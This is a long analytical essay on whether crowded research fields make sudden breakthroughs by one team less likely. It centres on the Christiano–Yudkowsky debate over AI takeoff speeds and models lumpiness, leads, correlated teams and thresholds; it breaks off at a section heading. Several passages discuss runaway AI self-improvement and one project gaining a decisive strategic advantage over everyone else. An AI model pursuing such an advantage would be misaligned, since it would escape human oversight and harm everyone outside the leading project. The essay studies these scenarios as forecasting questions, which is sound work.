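# Do crowded research fields make sudden breakthroughs by a single actor less likely?

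## The claim and the terms it depends on

A *crowded field* is a problem that already has many teams working on it or a lot of money going into it. Many people who forecast technology think that crowded fields seldom produce sudden breakthroughs by a single actor, meaning one team, firm or state. Competing groups quickly find the easy improvements, so each later advance tends to be small, and rivals who are only slightly behind soon match it. When few people are working on a problem, one group may find something large that everyone else has overlooked.

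People have debated this claim mostly in connection with AI. Some researchers expect AI to transform the world economy. They call the period in which its effects go from modest to transformative the *takeoff*, and describe it as fast or slow depending on its length. If crowded fields do progress gradually, and if AI is a crowded field when powerful systems are being developed, then powerful AI should arrive gradually and several groups should develop it. Otherwise, one project could get far ahead of all the others with little warning.

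The answer affects what people should do now, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains. In a slow takeoff, people would notice that something alarming was happening while they could still test weaker systems and involve governments, but the outcome would depend on ordinary political and economic competition, with nobody in control. In a fast takeoff, the safety work would have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever held the first system would decide what to do with it. Someone who expects a slow takeoff therefore has more reason to work on government and corporate policy.

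### How the dispute developed

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which many people improve many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in somewhere between a few hours and a few years, largely by improving itself, a process they called "foom". They debated again in person in 2011, and a 2013 book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collects both debates.

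Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over the gradualist side with *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), which revived some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. The research group AI Impacts made a similar case in the same period, and its *Will AI see sudden progress?* credits Christiano with having had "basically the same idea at the same time". The gradualist case is therefore itself a loose example of *simultaneous discovery*, also called a multiple, in which two or more teams independently make the same finding at about the same time.

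In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a long criticism of Christiano's essay, and the two then argued for several hours in a chat channel. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), sets out both positions in detail. Their views are more complicated than the labels "fast" and "slow" suggest. For example, Christiano, the gradualist, put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

### Christiano's argument

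Christiano has set out the core of his reasoning in three steps:

1. If a goal is obviously very valuable, many people will work on it, and they will try many approaches.
2. In fields with a lot of spending and impact, most technological progress is gradual, on most ways of measuring it.
3. Nobody has given a good reason to treat AI as an exception, of the kind that people could have given for nuclear weapons.

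The conclusion is probabilistic because the middle step contains "most" twice. That step is also a base rate, which depends on its *reference class*, the set of past cases it comes from.

The argument also needs a reason why crowding should make progress gradual. Christiano's is that a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to make than the thing itself, so if many people are trying, someone will make the worse version first. His *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018) adds that the worse version must have almost as big an impact. If it were useless, its earlier arrival would not make the impact of the good version any less sudden. He considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern in history.

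Suppose a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and collect six months of enormous profits. This argument works only if enough people are looking for such opportunities and can pay for them. In a neglected field, nobody may build the cheaper version, and the first version that anyone builds may already be a good one.

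Christiano also expects teams at the frontier to have taken the easy gains already. He agrees that an individual AI project often goes from failing to working when its members learn a trick they were missing. He thinks this rarely happens to the best system in the world, because the people who built it knew the tricks.

In the dialogue, Christiano makes two separate predictions. He expects things on which people have spent little to be easier to improve than things on which they have spent a lot. He also expects people to spend heavily on all the technologies relevant to powerful AI before it arrives, until the supply of skilled workers is the main limit. Someone could accept the general rule about crowding and still doubt that the decisive part of AI will be crowded. Christiano also said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on research and development jumped from $100 billion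 to $1 trillion in a single year. Even if performance rises smoothly with spending, it can jump over time if spending does.

Whether the decisive part of AI is crowded depends on the *field boundary*, the choice of which problem, method or industry counts as "the field" when someone measures effort and progress. A team may be the only one working on a method, even in an industry that spends billions. A section below discusses this difficulty.

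The number of teams in a field is a poor guide to the chance that one of them makes a sudden breakthrough, unless we also know the field's lumpiness and its effective number of independent efforts. *Lumpiness* is the degree to which progress comes from a few large discoveries rather than many small ones. If one idea accounts for most of the remaining gains, progress will still jump when one of a thousand teams finds it, although the others may find it soon afterwards. The *effective number of independent efforts* is the number of independent attempts the teams amount to after accounting for their shared methods and ideas. Fifty laboratories that read the same papers and train the same kind of model may amount to only a handful of attempts, and all of them can miss the same thing.

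### Four things that "sudden" can mean

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from the word "sudden", which covers at least four different events.

A *discontinuity* is a jump in a performance measure well above its earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures its size as the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that would have produced the same improvement. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the breadth of human ability.) If a measure has been growing by a fraction $g$ each year and one advance multiplies it by $J$, the size of the discontinuity is $\ln J / \ln(1+g)$ years. In AI Impacts' example, a new record for chess programs in 2007 was a discontinuity of a little over five years. The method requires some judgment about how to extend the old trend. It also excludes measures that start from zero,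 because otherwise the first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in that brand's scooters.

A *change in growth rate* is a lasting shift to a faster trend, with or without a jump. A *single-actor lead* is how long one team, firm or state has a capability before the next one reaches it. The remaining sense of "sudden breakthrough" is a jump in effects on the world, such as jobs lost or wars won.

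An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose twenty firms make batteries for delivery drones, and the best battery's energy per kilogram has risen by 5 per cent a year for decades. One firm then finds a recipe that raises it by 28 per cent at once, or five years of ordinary progress. Its rivals copy the recipe within two months and the old trend resumes. This is a discontinuity with hardly any single-actor lead and no change in growth rate. If nobody finds the recipe, but the same firm sets the record every year and stays three years ahead of the next, progress is smooth and the lead is long. Growth could also rise from 5 to 15 per cent a year without a jump. Even if growth stayed at 5 per cent, half a city's couriers could lose their jobs in the summer when drones first become able to cross the city and return on one charge.

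The distinction between leads and jumps matters for the fear that one actor will dominate. AI Impacts suggests that a party arguably needs a large discontinuity to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), meaning a lead big enough to overpower everyone else. This is only arguable because a party can hold a large lead without a jump, like the battery firm that is always three years ahead. Keeping such a lead may be hard, though, if progress in general accelerates. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* considers a leading project that discovers 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90 per cent from public work that its rivals can also read. Its lead grows slightly when measured in ideas but shrinks dramatically when measured in months. If everyone comes to move ten times as fast, a lead that used to be worth three years takes less than four months to close. But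 the project can also do ten times as much in those months, so a lead that is shorter in calendar time need not be less dangerous.

### The doubling test

Christiano defined slow takeoff in terms of world output, the total value of what the world economy produces, because he wanted a definition people could check. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year. World output was doubling roughly every 25 years when he and Yudkowsky debated, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an economic upheaval without modern precedent.

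The fast case may have older precedents. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, searched estimates of world output over thousands of years for doublings that were not preceded by a doubling four times as long. He found two, both around the time of the agricultural revolution, and one after 1300 that nearly qualified. The evidence is thin, because the early figures are mostly population estimates combined with an assumption that output per person barely changed. Christiano had thought that his threshold had no precedent, and he accepted that this was wrong but doubted the numbers.

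The test measures AI's effects on the economy, which can come abruptly even if the technology improves steadily, as *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out. Suppose AI's output grows tenfold every year while the rest of the economy stays at 100 units. When AI produces 12.5 units, world output is 112.5, only an eighth higher than four years earlier. One year later, AI produces 125 units and world output has doubled to 225. This world fails Christiano's test even though AI's output grew at a constant rate.

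For that reason, Davidson's *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separates how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact grows. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects more broadly to using world output to define takeoff. The test also doesn't account for the number of actors. One dominant company could produce a four-year doubling, and ten evenly matched companies could produce a one-year doubling with no warning, so either result would be only indirect evidence about whether a single actor had a lead.

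### Yudkowsky's view

Yudkowsky accepts that every invention has precursors, but he thinks it is a mistake to infer that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology will have even 10 per cent of the effect. He points out that no earlier cryptocurrency had both most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that the Wright brothers' prototypes did not fly 80 per cent slower than their successful aeroplane.

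Yudkowsky's explanation is that technologies often have a *threshold*, a point at which a small further change in an input produces a large change in the result. His usual example is the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splittings that each one causes. After ten thousand generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 is about 22,000 times weaker, and one with a factor of 1.001 is about 22,000 times stronger. Yudkowsky expects AI that improves AI to behave the same way, with a very small step between improvements that peter out and improvements that keep leading to more.

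Christiano replies that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. If a system could run away in a day, an earlier one could have run away in a month, and would have done so first. Yudkowsky answers that "before" might mean five days rather than five years. They disagree about how long the mediocre stage lasts, and neither the chain reaction nor the general rule about precursors can settle that.

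Yudkowsky puts more weight on the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are similar, but only humans build reactors, so he concludes that a modest change in design can produce a very wide range of abilities. Christiano responds that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas companies will try to make every AI system as useful as they can, and so will find such a change early. Yudkowsky grants that this could alter the path but insists that the large step exists and that someone could find it. Christiano's reply seems stronger on the narrow point, because abilities that nobody is optimising can change abruptly for reasons that would not apply to a product under heavy competition. But his reply does not show that AI development will involve no such step.

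The part of Yudkowsky's position most relevant to crowding is about where money is invested. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's term "secret" for something that people could know but few do. He thinks Christiano's forecast requires there to be no secrets on the route to powerful AI, so that nobody could spend $1 billion on the key approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky instead expects a strange prototype somewhat outside the main area of investment. The Wright Flyer accounted for a tiny part of all spending on ways to travel, and the first atomic pile for a tiny part of all military research. He argues that large advances often come where "investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". He is disputing Christiano's prediction that the relevant things will be heavily funded, not his prediction that heavily funded things are hard to improve quickly.

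Yudkowsky allows that AI might develop like chipmaking, with many rivals adding small improvements along a route everybody can see. He still expects abrupt and fatal results in that case, and he notes that even in chipmaking, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held an advantage over rivals that were spending billions. Christiano conceded that pulling ahead in a field with hundreds of billions of dollars of investment would be hard but possible.

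Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet that would separate their views early enough to matter. Christiano predicted that AI's revenues and usefulness would rise steadily in many industries. Yudkowsky thought the world economy would stay close to its usual course until the end, because regulation would keep weaker AI systems from changing much, and his view permitted both stagnation and sudden leaps along the way. Christiano complained that someone whose view allows so much should not get credit when a surprise arrives. With little to bet on, both argued from precedent. Yudkowsky cited nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and the Wright brothers, while Christiano cited the long and fairly smooth records of chess programs, ships and world output. Astral Codex Ten calls this exchange "reference class tennis", because there are enough past cases for each side to keep answering the other.

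## What mathematical models say about many parallel efforts

Simple models show why crowding should matter and when it stops mattering. Precedents do not show why, so they cannot settle the argument. People who followed the 2021 exchange reduced the claim to two quantities: how lumpy the available discoveries are and how much total effort goes into finding them. For a given lumpiness, more effort should make progress smoother.

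### Averaging over many discoveries

Suppose a field makes $N$ discoveries a year on average, all independent of one another, and a year's progress is the sum of their sizes. Let $c$ be the variation in size, meaning the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their average. The variation in yearly progress, measured the same way, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c^2}{N}}$$

The 1 accounts for chance variation in the number of discoveries each year, and the $c^2$ for variation in their size. If $c=1$, yearly progress varies by about 45 per cent in a field that makes 10 discoveries a year, 14 per cent in a field that makes 100, and 4.5 per cent in a field that makes 1,000. A year with half the usual progress is ordinary in the smallest of these fields and practically impossible in the largest.

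Crowding also makes any given discovery smaller relative to the field's rate of progress. A discovery fifty times the average size equals five years of progress in a field with 10 discoveries a year, which would be a discontinuity, but only about two and a half weeks of progress in a field with 1,000.

In the model, crowding smooths progress per year but not per discovery. Progress over any ten successive discoveries is just as uneven in a crowded field as in an empty one, but the crowd makes those ten in under four days instead of a year, so the irregularities cancel sooner. This partly supports the reasonable objection that extra people make progress faster rather than more continuous. If a very large step lies some fixed number of discoveries ahead, a crowd will reach it earlier.

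The formula also assumes that more teams make more discoveries. If new ideas get harder to find as a field ages, a tenfold rise in researchers may raise $N$ by a factor of much less than ten.

### When a few discoveries dominate

Averaging works well only if no single discovery makes up much of the total. Gabaix (2011) studied the same problem for firms in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, asking why national output varies as much as it does when the good and bad years of millions of firms should cancel out. If a million equal firms each varied independently by 12 per cent a year, total output would vary by 0.012 per cent, far below the roughly 1 per cent observed. When firms differ moderately in size, the variation is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{1+c^2}$, as in the formula for discoveries, but it still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

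The result changes if sizes follow a *power law*, in which the chance that a firm is bigger than $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-\zeta}$. The smaller the exponent $\zeta$ (zeta), the more the largest firms dominate. Gabaix showed that for exponents between 1 and 2, variation shrinks only as $1/N^{1-1/\zeta}$, and at exactly 1, which is close to the measured figure for American firms, only as $1/\ln N$. The same rule applies to a field's total output if the sizes of its discoveries follow a power law. Going from 10 discoveries a year to 1,000 cuts the variation tenfold in the ordinary case, about 4.6-fold with an exponent of 1.5, and threefold with an exponent of 1. With an exponent below 1, more discoveries do not reduce the variation. At 0.5, for example, a year's total is on average only about twice its largest discovery, however many discoveries the field makes.

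The table gives the expected size of the year's largest discovery as a share of the year's expected total. In the middle column, sizes follow an exponential distribution with $c=1$, as in the example above. Very large values are rare in this distribution.

| Discoveries a year | Exponential sizes | Power-law sizes, exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 42% |
| 100 | 5% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 9% |

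Arata (2020), in *The role of granularity in the variance and tail probability*, extended Gabaix's analysis and found that the size of the largest firm determines both the ordinary variation in total output and the chance of an extreme change. If discoveries behave like firms, an extraordinary year in a heavy-tailed field will usually come from one discovery rather than many good ones.

Nobody has good data on which column research belongs in, but *Economic returns of research*, by Sornette and Zajdenweber, argued for the right-hand one. It proposed that the money a country or company earns from research follows a power law with an exponent of about 1.5, so a few unpredictable innovations can account for a sizeable share of all the wealth that research creates. Because companies seldom record what their research earned, Sornette and Zajdenweber took the exponent from cinema takings. In 1993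 the most successful film, *Jurassic Park*, took in more than $868 million, almost forty times as much as the film ranked hundredth. They justified this proxy by arguing that films, like research projects, need talent, money, technology and luck. This is weak evidence for the exponent, although a pattern of a few huge successes and many small ones is plausible.

Hanson, the gradualist in the 2008 debate, suggested looking at citations, which are closer to research itself. He said that unusually lumpy citations, with far more of them than normal going to a few recent papers, would change his mind about AI. Citations are easy to count, but they measure how much attention a paper got, which can be very different from how much it improved anything.

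Whether progress looks smooth also depends on the scale. Improvements in technology often multiply, as when one idea doubles a machine's speed and the next raises it by a third, so their logarithms add. If the multipliers follow a power law, their logarithms follow an exponential distribution, which is the well-behaved case in the middle column. A field's performance could therefore rise smoothly on a logarithmic scale, where a discontinuity is measured in years of earlier progress, even if a few advances created most of the monetary value. Christiano's claim is mostly about performance and usefulness, and Yudkowsky's examples are mostly about effects on the world, so both could be describing the same field correctly.

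### How long the winner stays ahead

Smooth progress does not guarantee short leads, which need a model of their own. Let $n$ teams work separately on one problem, each with a constant success rate of 0.1 a year, so that a lone team would take ten years on average. With $n$ teams, the first success comes after an average of $10/n$ years. The other $n-1$ teams are still working and are no nearer or further than before, so the expected wait for the second success, which is the winner's lead, is

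$$\frac{10}{n-1}\ \text{years}$$

In the model, the winner's average lead is ten years with two teams, five with three, one with eleven, and about four months with thirty. Leads vary widely around these averages. With three teams, the winner has an 82 per cent chance of leading by more than a year. With thirty, the chance is about 5 per cent, which is small but not negligible if the consequences are severe.

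Economists, notably Glenn Loury in 1979 and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980, used similar assumptions to study how much firms would spend on research in a patent race and how soon an invention would arrive. In the simplest patent race, the winner takes the whole prize, so a lead of one day is worth as much as a lead of ten years. Crowding shortens the lead without making it less valuable, which is a reason not to be too reassured by close competition. How much a short lead matters depends on what the winner can do with it. A legal monopoly, for example, can turn a short lead into a lasting advantage.

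The assumption that teams never get nearer to success is convenient but unrealistic. Suppose instead that the problem has ten stages, which a team must finish in order and which take a year each on average. A lone team still needs ten years on average. The winner's expected lead is now about 2.4 years with three teams and about ten months with thirty. Going from three teams to thirty therefore cuts the lead to about a third, compared with a fourteenth in the simpler race. The lead shrinks less because a winner who finishes all ten stages in five years has been unusually lucky several times, and few other teams will have had the same luck.

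Copying shortens the winner's lead. Both versions assume that the losers learn nothing from the winner, but once they know a thing can be done, they can better judge which approaches deserve effort. If the first success triples everyone else's rate, a four-month lead in the thirty-team race shrinks to about six weeks. Secrecy would protect the lead only until others noticed what the winner could do.

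### How much better the winner is

Teams often compete on quality rather than on who finishes first. If each team's best result is a random draw from the same distribution, the leading team's margin is the gap between the best and second best of $n$ results. *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2016) analysed this gap to find how much a seller can charge above cost when buyers' tastes vary at random. It found that with many sellers, the markup is proportional to the expected gap between a buyer's favourite and the runner-up. The mathematics carries over to teams, although the paper did not apply it to research.

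The expected gap between the best team and the second best depends almost entirely on the top end of the distribution of quality. If quality has a ceiling and teams are evenly spread up to it, the gap with $n$ teams is $1/(n+1)$ of the range, or 9 per cent with 10 teams and 0.1 per cent with 1,000. A measure with a physical limit, such as the share of sunlight that a solar panel can turn into electricity, may behave like this once results are close to the limit. If quality follows the bell curve, the gap shrinks very slowly, and going from 10 teams to 1,000 only halves it. With an exponential distribution, the gap does not shrink. If the average result is 10 points, the best team is expected to beat the next by 10 points however many teams there are.

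If the quality of results follows a power law, the gap between the best and second-best results grows as teams join, but the ratio between them has the same distribution however many teams there are. With an exponent of 1.5, the best result is typically about 1.6 times as good as the second best and has a one-in-eight chance of being at least four times as good. Anyone who expects crowding to bring the leaders closer together is therefore assuming that quality has a ceiling, or at least that extreme results are very rare.

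To convert a gap in quality into a lead in time, we need to know how fast the runner-up is improving. A runner-up that is 10 points behind will reach the leader's current level in two years if it gains 5 points a year, or in three months if it gains 40. Crowded fields often move faster, so a lead of the same size may not last as long there as in a quiet field.

### Teams that make the same mistakes

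All these models treat the teams as independent. If instead the results of any two of $n$ teams have a correlation of $\rho$ (rho), the effective number of independent efforts is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The formula gives the number of independent teams whose average result would vary as much as the average of the correlated teams. For 100 teams with a correlation of 0.1, that number is about 9. For 1,000 teams it is still under 10, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$. Halving the correlation to 0.05 would raise the effective number for 100 teams from about 9 to about 17, which adding any number of teams that work in the same way as the rest could not do.

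Correlation between discoveries similarly weakens the averaging argument. If a field makes exactly 1,000 discoveries a year with $c=1$, and they are independent, its yearly progress varies by about 3 per cent. If every pair of discoveries has a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because they depend on the same tools or theory, yearly progress varies by about 32 per cent, so even a very large field can have good and bad years.

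The effective number does not belong in the formula for the winner's lead, though. Thirty teams that do exactly the same thing are worth one independent effort, so they may all miss an idea for years, but they will also all succeed on the same day, and the lead will be zero. Correlation makes a crowd more likely to overlook something large, but also likely to catch up quickly once somebody points it out. The main risk of a long lead comes from an outsider who does not share the crowd's assumptions and whose method the crowd cannot easily adopt.

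I do not know of a way to estimate $\rho$ from a head count; we have to look at what teams are doing.

### Bottlenecks and substitutes

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed recent version of the averaging argument. Its safety plans rely on what it calls approximate continuity, the claim that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go into them. The paper allows that capabilities could still rise very suddenly in calendar time if those inputs do. Part of its case is that when thousands of people work on something, the work splits into many sub-problems, and a jump in one seldom causes a jump in the whole.

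Sub-problems can be complements, meaning that the whole needs all of them. Suppose a job has ten steps that take equal time, and somebody makes one step instantaneous. The job now takes nine tenths as long, a speedup of only 11 per cent, because the other nine steps have become the bottleneck. Sub-problems can also be substitutes, meaning that progress on one can replace progress on another. The total is then a sum of many contributions, and it varies proportionally less than they do as long as they do not all rise and fall together. If ten methods contribute equally and one doubles its contribution, the total rises by 10 per cent.

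The argument has exceptions for both complements and substitutes. With complements, supplying the last missing piece can produce a jump. If a machine is only as good as its worst component, and nine components score 100 while the tenth scores 20, then raising the tenth to 100 makes the machine five times better. Shah and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which people solve one sub-problem while others remain. A crowded field offers some protection against such a jump, because a component that holds back everything else is an obvious place to put effort, so it is unlikely to stay at 20 for long unless it is very hard to improve. With substitutes, the effect of a jump in one method depends on whether the methods' contributions add up. If users can drop nine methods and move entirely to the best one, the total follows the best method, and a jump in that method produces an equal jump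 in the total.

### Who takes the easy gains

Shah and colleagues add that researchers try the easiest improvements first, so large jumps become harder to find over time. Christiano relies on the same idea.

How much crowding smooths progress depends on whether researchers can tell in advance which ideas are big. Suppose a field has 1,000 possible improvements whose sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5. The largest is typically about 100 times the size of the smallest, the tenth largest about 22 times, and the hundredth about 5 times. If researchers can recognise the big ones and take them in order, the largest remaining after 100 discoveries is about a twentieth of the size of the first. Progress comes in large jumps at first and small steps later, and a crowded field reaches the small steps sooner. If researchers cannot recognise the big ones and try ideas at random, the largest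 has a 90 per cent chance of still being undiscovered after 100 discoveries, and it is equally likely to turn up at any point.

Real research lies somewhere between these cases. Yudkowsky's "secrets" are ideas whose size almost nobody recognises, so his view implies that AI is close to the random case for the ideas that matter most. Cost also matters, because the easiest improvement may not be the largest, and a large but expensive one may not be made until somebody can pay for it.

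A new approach can also replace the whole list of ideas. Shah and colleagues accept that a large enough paradigm shift could bring a new set of sub-problems and a different rate of progress. They also think a radically new way of training models could be a discontinuous improvement on the old one, though they consider this unlikely.

### Thresholds

Yudkowsky's main mechanism for a jump does not require a large discovery. A small change can have large consequences if it crosses a threshold, as in his example of the nuclear chain reaction. Averaging applies only to the size of the changes people make, so it is not evidence against such a threshold.

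When the multiplication factor $k$ is below the threshold of 1, each initial splitting leads to a total of $1/(1-k)$ splittings. Suppose engineers raise $k$ by 0.01 a year. Ten years before the threshold, when $k$ is 0.90, each initial splitting leads to 10 in total. Five years before, it leads to 20, one year before to 100, and five weeks before to 1,000. A weaker version does come first, as Christiano says, and people who watch closely can see the rise, but most of it happens at the very end. The length of the warning period also depends on how fast $k$ rises. If engineers raised it by 0.01 a day instead of 0.01 a year, the ten years would become ten days.

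Crowding can make a sudden breakthrough by one team less likely if many teams are trying to raise $k$ itself, because each will move it only slightly. A team working alone might raise $k$ by 0.05 in one step from 0.96, where each splitting leads to 25, which would take it past the threshold of 1. The atomic bomb is the usual example, and its developers were aiming for a runaway reaction from the start.

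Thresholds also change how much a short lead matters. Suppose that a team's capability doubles at regular intervals once it crosses the threshold, and that the winner crosses four months before anyone else, as in the race between thirty teams. If the doubling time is two years, the winner is about 13 per cent ahead when the second team crosses. If it is two weeks, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expects, the winner has doubled its capability about nine times and is roughly 500 times ahead. If growth is fast enough, even three hundred competitors are too few to keep the winner within reach.

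Shah and colleagues consider thresholds the most convincing argument for a jump, but they expect the effect to be small, since many fields have thresholds and few have jumps. Their example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Averaged over many tasks, performance with this method improves smoothly as models grow. It beats direct answering only above a certain model size because that is where its smooth curve crosses the smooth curve for direct answering.

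Christiano expects most new technologies to arrive this way. If an established method improves by 10 per cent a year, and a new one is only a quarter as good but improves by 60 per cent a year, the new method catches up after about 3.7 years. The best available performance never jumps, although its growth rate rises sharply when the new method takes over. Anyone following both methods has more than three years' notice. Christiano thinks that in large fields people do follow both, and invest heavily in the new one well before it overtakes. In small fields, often nobody looks until afterwards. He allows that a private project can surprise the field by working for years before announcing anything, but he thinks such surprises get smaller relative to the field as it grows.

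### Why fields become crowded

All the models so far assume a crowded field and derive its effect on progress, but the causation may run the other way, with people crowding into fields because progress there is already gradual. If a field offers many small, valuable improvements, people of ordinary ability can contribute and employers will pay for their work. Most people can find nothing to do in a field whose remaining progress depends on a few large, difficult ideas.

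An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose half of all fields are smooth and half are lumpy, and that 80 per cent of the smooth ones attract crowds but only 40 per cent of the lumpy ones do. The probability that a crowded field is lumpy is then one third, compared with one half for all fields. Crowded fields have fewer jumps in this example even though crowds have no influence on progress, so a government could not make a lumpy field smooth by spending more on it.

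A field can also become crowded because one team made a sudden breakthrough and others rushed in to exploit it. For some years, the field is then both crowded and known for that breakthrough. This would make crowded fields look more prone to sudden breakthroughs than they are, so the two kinds of reverse causation partly offset each other in historical data.

Reverse causation weakens the forecast more than the correlation. If people came to a field for its small improvements, their presence is good evidence that such improvements are available now, but much weaker evidence about what will follow, because few of them chose the field knowing what its later stages would be like. The best test would be whether progress became smoother after fields grew crowded for outside reasons, such as a war or a change in government priorities.

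## How the boundary drawn around a field changes the answer

Any test of the crowding claim has to classify fields as crowded or uncrowded, and the same work can count as either, depending on how broadly its field is defined. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were working on heavier-than-air flying machines, but a fair number were working on balloons and airships. The brothers' field was therefore uncrowded if it included only powered aeroplanes, but somewhat crowded if it included all aircraft.

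A commenter on the 2021 exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky turned this into an objection. If a small start-up succeeds where large companies failed, a defender of Christiano's claim can say that nobody else was working on that exact problem, so the field was uncrowded. That may be true, but people could say it after almost any surprise, because surprises usually come from somebody doing what others were not. If defenders can redefine the field after the event to include only the winner, no event can count against the claim.

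### Technology X

The critic's main example was an imagined method called Technology X. In it, thousands of people work on AI, nearly all of them on versions of one approach, but a small group uses Technology X instead and builds the first AI that transforms the world. Before the event, a gradualist would have forecast no jump because AI was crowded. Afterwards, the same gradualist could say that the jump fits the rule because Technology X was not crowded.

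A gradualist might answer that transformative AI will have to be good at science, and that people already use AI for science, for example to predict the shapes of proteins. On this view, the relevant field is already crowded and will stay that way. The critic replies that this assumes what it needs to prove, since nobody has explained why the field should be defined as "AI for science" rather than something narrower or wider.

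In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes an extreme form of the scenario, in which a small team with very little computing power sets off a "foom" within months at most. The obvious objection is that somebody would already have found so powerful a method, and Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential seldom have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, including the 2025 "torpedo" baseball bat, which is thickest closer to the player's hands than a standard bat. Professional teams spend enormous sums on winning, but very little of that money went into the shape of the bat. The example is good evidence that a crowd can overlook something simple, but much weaker evidence that it can overlook something enormous, because a better bat wins a few more games without changing the sport much.

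Christiano answered that the argument for Technology X would apply equally to solar panels, rockets, computer chips or any other technological goal, since a small group with a neglected method could have leapt ahead in any of them. If such leaps were common, they would appear in the history of those goals. For algorithms, he guessed that about 10 per cent of progress on problems people care about, on a logarithmic scale, comes from big jumps and 90 per cent from fairly smooth improvement, though he said he did not know the area deeply. His reply answers the charge of hindsight only if historians also define past fields by their goals. A record that lists "solar panels" as one field and "Technology X" as another would not allow a fair comparison.

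### Narrow fields and wide ones

Another commenter saw no problem for the model, because progress should be jumpier in a narrow field. In the averaging model, the combined progress of a hundred similar narrow fields is ten times steadier than that of any one of them. Computer chips may work this way. The chip designer Jim Keller has described their steady improvement as a series of S-shaped curves, in which each technique for shrinking transistors improves quickly for a while and then levels off. Progress is therefore less even in any one technique than across the whole industry.

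The critic accepted this and asked how to average the narrow fields. Suppose an industry uses 100 methods that contribute equally, its performance normally rises by 5 per cent a year, and one method suddenly becomes fifty times better. The size of the jump for the whole industry depends on the measure:

| Measure of the whole industry | Improvement | Equivalent years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the methods' logarithms | 4% | 0.8 |
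| Total output of all methods | 49% | 8 |
| Best method available | 50-fold | 80 |

The last row applies to somebody who can switch entirely to the best method. An average that gives every military technology equal weight would show only a modest jump in 1945, but the jump would be very large for a general who wanted to destroy a city.

The critic also thought that the impact of inventions is heavy-tailed, so sensible averaging would still leave jumps. The power-law calculations above support this if the exponent is low. Christiano thought it implausible that more than 30 per cent of progress comes from methods that appear from nowhere and overtake competitors. Another commenter replied that even if the share were far smaller, the few successes could still have an outsized effect. Both could be right, because counting inventions is different from adding up their effects.

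### Start-ups as a test

Some start-ups beat companies with far more money, which seems to be good evidence for sudden breakthroughs. One reply to the critic was that we should look at all start-ups, including the failures. If they earned investors an average of 100 per cent a year while the rest of the economy earned 5 per cent, crowded industries would have to be full of large opportunities that nobody had noticed. If they earned 10 per cent, the difference would look like ordinary payment for risk.

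Average returns are a poor test of suddenness, though. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of 100 start-ups. Ninety-nine fail completely and one returns $110 million. The investor has earned an ordinary 10 per cent, but one firm has grown 110-fold and may have transformed its industry. The return shows that investors judged the chance of success about right, but they could do that without knowing which firm would succeed or when.

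The critic's general point was that expected progress can be smooth when actual progress is not. Suppose a field has a one-in-ten chance each year of finding a method that makes its product ten times better, and otherwise makes no progress. If quality starts at 1, its expected value is 1.9 after one year, 4.7 after five years and 6.9 after ten. These values lie on a smooth curve, but actual quality never follows it, because it stays at 1 until the discovery and is 10 from then on. The point weakens arguments from investors' returns and smooth forecasts, but not arguments from historical records, which show what happened rather than what people expected.

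The commenter also pointed out in 2021 that, although the most successful start-ups can be worth billions of dollars within a few years, none had reached a trillion in under a decade. A project that could rival the rest of the world would have to be larger still. The critic doubted that economic size sets such a limit. If the laws of physics allowed a particle collider to destroy the world, economic history could still look just like ours, and the collider's tiny cost relative to world output would not show that it was safe. Christiano replied that he was predicting fairly continuous growth in AI's performance, not that AI was safe or that the risk would emerge gradually. The record of start-ups is therefore some evidence about how fast a project can grow by selling things, but little evidence about how much harm it could do.

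The kind of start-up matters too. A handful of people can make a video game that earns tens of millions of dollars, but a company building self-driving cars needs billions before it has much to sell, and it competes with its rivals largely for investors. If Technology X is expensive to develop, its inventors will need to show funders promising results, and they may no longer be a small group by the time it works. The critic found this plausible but noted that it would not make Technology X predictable long in advance.

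### A worse version first

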